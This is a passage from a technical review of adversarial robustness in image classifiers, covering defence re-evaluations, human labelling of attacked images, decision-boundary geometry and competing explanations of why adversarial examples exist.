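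- **CrossMax.** This rule combines the layers' logits. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers. The final score for a class is its third highest value, so one or two badly fooled layers should not decide the label.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that this defence, without adversarial training, achieved robust accuracies of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Light adversarial training raised these to 78.13% and 51.28%. The best figures in the RobustBench ranking at the time were 73.71% and 42.67%. Targeted attacks produced recognisable pictures of the target class, and the researchers concluded from experiments with variations of CrossMax that gradient masking was very unlikely.

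In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and found severe gradient masking. The loss had sharp spikes around each image, mostly because of the defence's randomness. They also applied Zimmermann and colleagues' test, which plants an adversarial image near every original, and the defence's own evaluation passed it only 60% of the time.

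Their attack combined known remedies. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average while computing the perturbation, then tried the result on the complete defence. Leaving out part of a defence often weakens an attack, but here it helped, because CrossMax spoiled the gradients. They also averaged gradients over up to 100 random settings and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. Each row of the table adds to the PGD attack in the row above, except the last, which takes the better of this attack and a version of AutoPGD:

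| Attack, budget 8/255 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbation computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random settings | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, tuned steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

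These figures come from 100 test images with ten runs each, and varied by about two points between runs. AutoAttack's 61.8% is lower than the original 71.88% mainly because the original figure was measured on a combination of three such models. Zhang and colleagues did not attack that combination or the adversarially trained version because neither was public. The much lower results for the basic defence leave little reason to trust the higher claims.

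The first version of the re-evaluation ran several attacks in a row and mistakenly measured each one's budget from the previous result instead of the original image, so the total change could be many times larger than allowed. Fort found the mistake. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program, which is a sensible precaution for any attack.

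The defence's recognisable pictures probably come from its input stage. Every gradient passes through the reduced versions of the image, which strengthens broad shapes. The multi-resolution components in Direct Ascent Synthesis have a similar effect on CLIP models that have no defence. The defence's pictures also needed a far larger budget than 8/255. A search can make good progress over long distances and still miss adversarial images close to the original, where spikes in the loss matter most. Some of the perturbations that broke the defence within 8/255 also had recognisable shapes, such as dog-like features on a cat.

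Recognisable perturbations therefore do not prove that a classifier is robust. The same objection applies to Tsipras and colleagues' argument that their large-budget pictures are evidence that adversarial training does not mask gradients. The pictures show that the gradients are useful over long distances, but only strong attacks within the small budget can test robustness within that budget. The search can fail even over long distances, as it did in unlimited attacks on several respected robust networks.

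### When people also see the target

A targeted attack exposes a classifier's mistake only if the altered image still belongs to the source class. The images made with large perturbation budgets often don't. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their larger budgets could change an image's true class, in which case no classifier could be usefully trained against them.

The problem already appears at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy and collected the 2,629 test images it misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these images, and the three people then labelled the unmodified versions. The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the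 originals. GPT-4 was right on 44% of the attacked images.

They called an image valid if two of the four people gave it the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In about 280 of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The others showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

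Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy grows with network size and the amount and quality of training data. In their formula, it levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46% if people correctly labelled every image that the network did. The two figures are close, but the human estimate depends on that assumption and on three people who knew the research. CIFAR-10 images are also small and hard to recognise, so some of the invalid ones may have been unclear before the attack. A larger study with independent participants could change the human estimate by several percentage points.

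An attack with a budget of 8/255 is usually invisible on an ordinary network because it can change patterns that people ignore. On a robust network, an attack with the same budget has to change features that people use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments that fit this account. Small L2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs fooled people more easily when the attacked network was robust, while images made with ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look.

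Studies of images made with ordinary networks disagree about how much people see in them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often anticipate the machine's label, for pictures ranging from television static to photographs of objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's agreement with the machine was weak and depended on which images and answer choices the experimenters offered. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With these factors controlled, agreement fell almost to chance.

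Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that even subtle perturbations have some influence on people. Influencing a person's judgement is a much weaker effect than changing the label they give. A person may find one picture of an elephant slightly more clock-like than another and still call both elephants. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of ImageNet classifiers trained at 4/255, argues that even a robust classifier need not sort images as people do.

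An evaluator who reports a targeted success rate on a robust classifier should show a sample of the successful images to people who don't know the target, and let them choose among all the classes or answer freely. If most people still name the source class for an image, the attack fooled the classifier. If most name the target class, the attack changed what the picture shows, and the classifier's answer is reasonable. Images on which people can't agree should be counted separately, because neither label is clearly right.

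## What attacks reveal about decision boundaries

Every successful attack finds an image on the far side of a decision boundary. Researchers have used such images to estimate how close the boundaries are to ordinary photographs and how much they curve, and to investigate why they are so close.

### Bounds from success and failure

A successful targeted attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an image to the target class's region. If an attack changes the label of a dog photograph to "teapot" with a perturbation whose L2 norm is 2.4, the nearest image labelled "teapot" is at most 2.4 away. A failed attack doesn't give a lower bound. If an attack limited to an L2 norm of 2 fails, the distance could still be less than 2, because a better search might have succeeded.

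The attacker can often tighten the upper bound on the distance to the target class with little computation, by checking labels along the straight line between the original and the attacked image. If "teapot" already appears at a distance of 2.1, that becomes the new bound. The line may also pass through "fox" before it reaches "teapot", which shows that an image labeled "fox" lies closer to the original than 2.1.

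The size of a successful perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and the bound is loose if the attack goes deep into the target class's region. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, as does the Carlini–Wagner attack when its confidence parameter is zero, but PGD with a fixed number of steps may use its whole budget even if a smaller perturbation would succeed. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) ran seven untargeted attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network. The average L2 norm of a successful perturbation ranged from 0.157 for the Carlini–Wagner attack to 5.756 for LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels at a time without using gradients. An estimate of the distance to the boundary based on LocalSearch alone would be about 37 times as large as one based on the Carlini–Wagner attack.

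A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that covers every image within some distance. Suppose someone proves that the gap between the dog's logit and any other class's logit can change by at most 4 per unit of L2 distance. With logits of 8 for dog, 6 for fox and 1 for teapot, the fox logit cannot overtake the dog logit within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5, and the teapot logit cannot overtake it within 7/4 = 1.75. The successful attack gives an upper bound, so the nearest "teapot" image is between 1.75 and 2.1 away.

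Randomized smoothing, which Kaur and colleagues used in their work on aligned gradients, provides a certificate without any analysis of the network's weights. The smoothed classifier returns the network's most frequent label for noisy copies of the image. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the winning label appears with a probability p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

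σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give a certified distance of 0.58. Evaluators estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier and not to the network inside it.

Certificates can be very cautious. A distance without a certificate may contain an adversarial image or none.

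### How flat the nearest boundary is

DeepFool treats each boundary as flat at every step. Morimoto and colleagues produced data that can be used to check this approximation. They attacked each adversarial image a second time to push it out of its wrong class, then measured the cosine similarity between the original perturbation and the reverse of the second one.

If the boundary is flat, the shortest perturbations across it and back lie along the same line, at right angles to the boundary, so their similarity should be 1. A longer perturbation must have crossed the boundary at a slant, and its expected similarity is the shortest distance divided by its length. The table compares this prediction with measurements on CIFAR-10, using 0.157 as the shortest distance and DeepFool as the second attack.

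| First attack | Average L2 norm | Similarity if the boundary is flat | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.157 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Iterated sign method | 0.270 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HopSkipJump (sees only labels) | 0.468 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| JSMA | 0.724 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Single-step sign method | 1.139 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

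The first four rows fit a flat boundary closely, but the single-step method does not, perhaps because a few images that needed very large steps raised its average norm. The distances are also tiny. A norm of 0.157 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than one grey level. The fit was worse on ImageNet, where the network was VGG-19. Of the attacks, DeepFool found the shortest perturbations there, with an average norm of 0.145, so a flat boundary would give a similarity of 1.00 for DeepFool and 0.94 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The measured values were 0.78 and 0.84. Either the boundaries there bend more or the attacks did not find the shortest route across them.

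### How many directions lead to a wrong label

Szegedy and colleagues' early explanation was that adversarial images occupy small, isolated pockets. Later researchers, including Tramèr, Papernot and others in 2017, looked for whole subspaces of adversarial images instead. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured such subspaces around 100 CIFAR-10 test images:

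1. Find the smallest perturbation that gives the image any wrong label.
2. Find the smallest one at right angles to the first.
3. Continue, keeping each new perturbation at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
4. Draw 100 random directions that mix the perturbations found so far, and use binary search to find the boundary along each.

They did this for two architectures, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5. Their accuracy figures for one pair of networks imply the following numbers of images, out of 100, with a boundary within a given distance:

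| L2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Robust, 1st direction | Robust, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A linear classifier with ten classes could not have a tenth independent adversarial direction. Nine flat boundaries separate the source class from the others, so the shortest perturbations can use at most nine independent directions, and any direction at right angles to all nine leaves every logit gap unchanged. The ordinary network nevertheless had a tenth direction within 0.5 for every image, and the search went on to find 50. Its boundaries must therefore bend within a few times the distance to the nearest one. DeepFool's linear approximation can be good for a single short step but poor over the wider region around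 the image.

The random mixtures also reached a boundary at similar distances, and the average distance grew smoothly as Paiton and colleagues added directions. This is good evidence against isolated pockets, but the averages are probably too low because they exclude every direction that reached the edge of the valid pixel range before reaching a boundary. That was up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the robust one, and the boundary is likely to be far away in those directions.

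Adversarial training moved the boundaries farther away and flattened them. The training method affected both distance and curvature more than the architecture or the accuracy did. Adversarial training also made the wrong labels found in the 50 directions more varied for every source class except bird and ship, eight of the ten. An attacker with a particular target may therefore find more classes bordering a robust network's source region, though all of them are farther away.

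### Attacking an adversarial image again

Morimoto and colleagues attacked adversarial images a second time to recover the label of the original photograph. An adversarial image that barely crosses the boundary is still next to the region it came from, so an untargeted attack on it should return it to the source class. The method assumes a detector has already flagged the image, because a second attack on an unmodified photograph would give it a wrong label.

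The method recovered the correct label for at least 91% of images after untargeted attacks, across seven attacks and three datasets. For CIFAR-10 images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool returned them to the correct class with a perturbation about 0.0003 long, roughly 500 times shorter than the original perturbation.

Targeted attacks were harder to undo. Morimoto and colleagues aimed at the classes ranked second to fifth for the unmodified image. On CIFAR-10, with the iterated sign method as the second attack, they got these results:

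| Rank of the target | Iterated sign attack: L2 norm | Labels recovered | Single-step attack: L2 norm | Labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.27 | 99.8% | 1.06 | 95.7% |
| 3rd | 0.35 | 93.7% | 6.08 | 27.1% |
| 4th | 0.40 | 89.8% | 8.55 | 15.2% |
| 5th | 0.44 | 84.8% | 9.18 | 12.2% |

The final 12.2% is barely better than picking one of the nine other classes at random. This may be partly because a third class can lie between the target and the source. In the earlier example of a narrow success, the attack reached logits of 5 for dog, 5.8 for fox and 6 for teapot. A second attack that lowers the teapot logit makes fox the winner, so the defender concludes that the photograph showed a fox. The gradient may also point away from the source's region even when the two regions touch.

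Where a perturbation ends matters more than its size. For fifth-ranked targets on ImageNet, the method recovered 57% of the labels with HopSkipJump, whose perturbations had an average norm of 53, but only 14% with the single-step attack, whose norm was 24. HopSkipJump starts from an image of the target class and moves along the boundary towards the original, so it finishes at the boundary, whereas one long step can land deep inside the target's region.

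Morimoto and colleagues illustrate both reasons with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map. These maps distort distances, so they cannot establish which regions touch. An attacker who knew about the method could defeat it by continuing the attack until the target class had a large lead and a third class was the runner-up.

### A boundary planted by the defender

An attack that minimises distance finds the nearest boundary, whether or not crossing it changes the final answer. Lindqvist (2020) used this in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* to build the Target Training defence. The network has two outputs for each class, such as "dog" and "dog 2", and trains on every image twice, once with each label. To classify an image, the defence adds the two probabilities for each class and picks the largest sum.

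A photograph of a dog is then almost on the boundary between "dog" and "dog 2". An attack on the doubled outputs can cross that boundary with hardly any perturbation, but adding the two outputs still gives "dog". Lindqvist reported 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, higher than the 84.3% an ordinary network achieved on unmodified images. The dummy-class defence that Yu and colleagues weakened uses a similar trick.

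The protection should vanish once the attacker includes the sum in the attacked model, because the planted boundary is then no longer a boundary. A later paper, Lindqvist (2021), *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, contains results for both cases:

| Untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, attack on the full classifier | Accuracy, attack without the summing layer |
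|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| DeepFool | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 21.3% | 84.2% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 7.1% | 76.3% |

The network in the PGD row had trained on PGD images with the extra labels. Including the sum broke the defence in the last two rows but made no difference in the first two. Lindqvist computed the first two attacks with one library and the last two with another. The libraries may have treated the summing layer differently, so that the first two attacks ran against the doubled outputs in both columns.

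The results on undefended networks also suggest that the attacks were faulty. A targeted Carlini–Wagner L2 attack lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.0%, whereas Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image. On MNIST, untargeted PGD with a budget of 0.3 left an undefended network 90.7% accurate. An error in the set-up is a more likely explanation than Lindqvist's conclusion that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones. An attacker could avoid the planted boundary with a targeted loss on the sum, −log(p_t + p_t′), where t and t′ are the target's two outputs, because shifting probability between "dog" and "dog 2" would not reduce this loss.

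### Three explanations for nearby boundaries

Researchers do not agree on why boundaries lie so close to ordinary images. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still calls it an open question. Goodfellow and colleagues' answer was that networks are too linear. Three later accounts make claims that experiments can test:

| Account | Why a small change is enough | What would support it |
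|---|---|---|
| Dimpled manifold | Training leaves the boundary nearly parallel to the surface on which natural images lie | Perturbations that leave this surface more steeply than random ones do |
| Useful features | Networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the class | A network that learns only from these patterns and still recognises ordinary images |
| High-dimensional geometry | Each class's region extends in almost every direction | Regions that come close to any image, but less so in robust networks |

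### Do boundaries hug the data?

Natural images lie roughly on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) picture this surface as a flat sheet inside a box, with red and blue points scattered over it to represent two classes. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole sheet, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes below the red points and above the blue ones, rather than forming a vertical wall between the colours. An attack then needs only a tiny vertical move to change the label. The move looks like noise because it does not lead towards any natural image of the other class.

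In a small network with two or three input values, the boundary first clung to the data and then formed dimples. On CIFAR-10, the distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, so this result is weaker evidence that the boundary first clings to the data.

For larger images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the surface with an autoencoder. They measured the ratio of an adversarial perturbation's total length to the length of its component along the surface. They also ran PGD with steps confined to the surface and, separately, with steps perpendicular to it.

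| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length ratio for a random perturbation | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Length ratio for an adversarial perturbation | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Distance needed along the surface, relative to ordinary PGD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Distance needed at right angles, relative to ordinary PGD | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The last two rows are weaker evidence for the model than they seem. Leaving the surface adds almost nothing to the attack's length, while staying on it makes the attack several times longer. But the surface has only 16 of MNIST's 784 dimensions, so nearly every direction leaves it, and adversarial perturbations should be compared with random ones. They left the surface more steeply than random perturbations only on CIFAR-10, and followed it more closely on MNIST and ImageNet.

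The same ratio explains the extra distance, because confining an attack to the surface works like a mask. If the logits are roughly linear, the required distance should grow by factors of 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, which are close to the measured values. The experiment therefore shows that the surface is a small part of the space, but it provides little evidence that training makes gradients point away from the surface.

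The approximation is also rough. The autoencoder's copies of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.9 away from the originals, about 26 times the length of an adversarial perturbation. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by using data from a known generative model. Most adversarial examples left the surface there too, but the experiment did not compare them with random directions, so the result has the same weakness. Researchers have also found adversarial images on the surface, which they regard as ordinary generalisation errors.

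The dimpled manifold model is better at explaining what perturbations look like. Perturbations confined to the surface near which natural images lie were recognisable. In one CIFAR-10 example, the attack coloured a plane and shortened its wings to make it look like a bird. Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples, which lengthens the route off the surface and makes attacks more likely to move along it. This would explain why attacks on robust networks produce visible features of the target class.

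### Patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and others proposed that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the class but that people ignore. Their main experiment used targeted attacks to make training data. With two classes, cat and guacamole, it works like this:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled photographs.
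2. Use it to turn every cat into an adversarial "guacamole" and every guacamole into an adversarial "cat".
3. Train a new network on only these images, under their target labels.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. A network that learned from the visible objects would call cats "guacamole". But the network trained on this set still labelled a good share of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real images of the target class.

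Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the result. Suppose the first boundary runs a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamoles. The attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the guacamoles up by 2ε. A new boundary that fits the moved images and their new labels must pass between each image's old and new positions, so it ends up close to the first boundary. Shamir and colleagues accept that this need not contradict the account based on features.

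Adversarial images made to fool one network often fool a second, which may even choose the same wrong class, as the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out. This transfer favours the features account, because networks that learn the same predictive patterns from the same data would make the same mistakes. If the mistakes came from random quirks of one network, other networks should not share them. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem their model has not solved, and suggest only that a common image surface may help to explain it.

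Two replies from 2019 limit the claim. Goh found some evidence that the perturbations contain faint but visible traces of the target class, which could explain part of the new network's accuracy. Nakkiran designed perturbations to fool one network but not identically trained copies of it. These hardly transferred, and showed almost no sign of containing patterns that generalise. Some adversarial images therefore exploit quirks of a single network, but an attacker has to search for them specifically, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly exploit patterns that networks share.

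### Regions that extend in almost every direction

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' theorem uses the volume of each class's region to explain why decision boundaries are nearby. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli examined the shape of these regions in trained networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They define a class's perceptual manifold as all images for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they run a targeted attack with no limit on perturbation size, starting from uniform random noise and taking gradient steps that raise the class's probability until it passes 0.9.

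They describe the spread of the samples with the participation ratio:

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 100.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and over 135,000 for the image–text model CLIP, even when the "class" was a string of random letters. Nearly all the samples looked like noise.

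Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, down to about 250, and the search had to move the noise further to reach the class. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the search produced recognisable pictures for a few classes with the lowest ratios, including dog, deer and horse. The pattern also held on ImageNet.

Distance and participation ratio are not fully independent. A large sample of untouched noise images has a participation ratio of about 3,072, the maximum, because every pixel value varies equally. If the search moves these images only a short distance, the ratio stays near 3,072. The ratio measures how widely the search's endpoints are spread, not how many dimensions the region has. Any such region that contains an image has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to any pixel value keeps the probability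 above 0.9.

In ordinary networks, almost any noise image lies close to an image that the network confidently assigns to any given class, which fits the finding that attacks can reach nearly every target. Each measured distance is an upper bound, so a better search could only find shorter ones. The comparison across networks does not show whether shrinking these high-confidence regions makes a network robust or robust training shrinks them as a side effect.

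### Large changes that leave the label alone

A classifier can also fail by keeping its label when the picture has plainly changed. In 2019, Jacobsen, Behrmann and others called this excessive invariance. They used invertible networks to build images with the logits of one picture and the appearance of another.

In a linear classifier with ten classes and 3,072 pixel values, the class probabilities depend on only nine differences between logits. The picture can therefore change in 3,063 independent directions, within the valid pixel range, without altering any probability. Salvatore and colleagues' noise images are an extreme case in deep networks, which still assign the label "cat" after everything that looks like a cat has been removed.

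A targeted attack on an ordinary network exposes two failures at once. For example, a tiny perturbation can cause the network to label a photograph of a teapot "dog". The network is too sensitive to the perturbation, which changes the label but leaves the image close to the original. It is also too insensitive to the subject of the image, because it gives the perturbed teapot the same label as a photograph of a dog, even though the two images are far apart.

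Adversarial training makes a classifier less likely to change its label when it shouldn't, but can make it more likely to keep its label when the correct one changes. Suppose two images with different correct labels lie within ε of each other. A classifier that labels one correctly and keeps that label for every image within ε of it must mislabel the other. A failed targeted attack at that budget would then count as a success for the classifier, even though the label should have changed. An evaluator can look for such cases by replacing part of an image with the corresponding part of an image from another class and asking people at what point the correct label changes.
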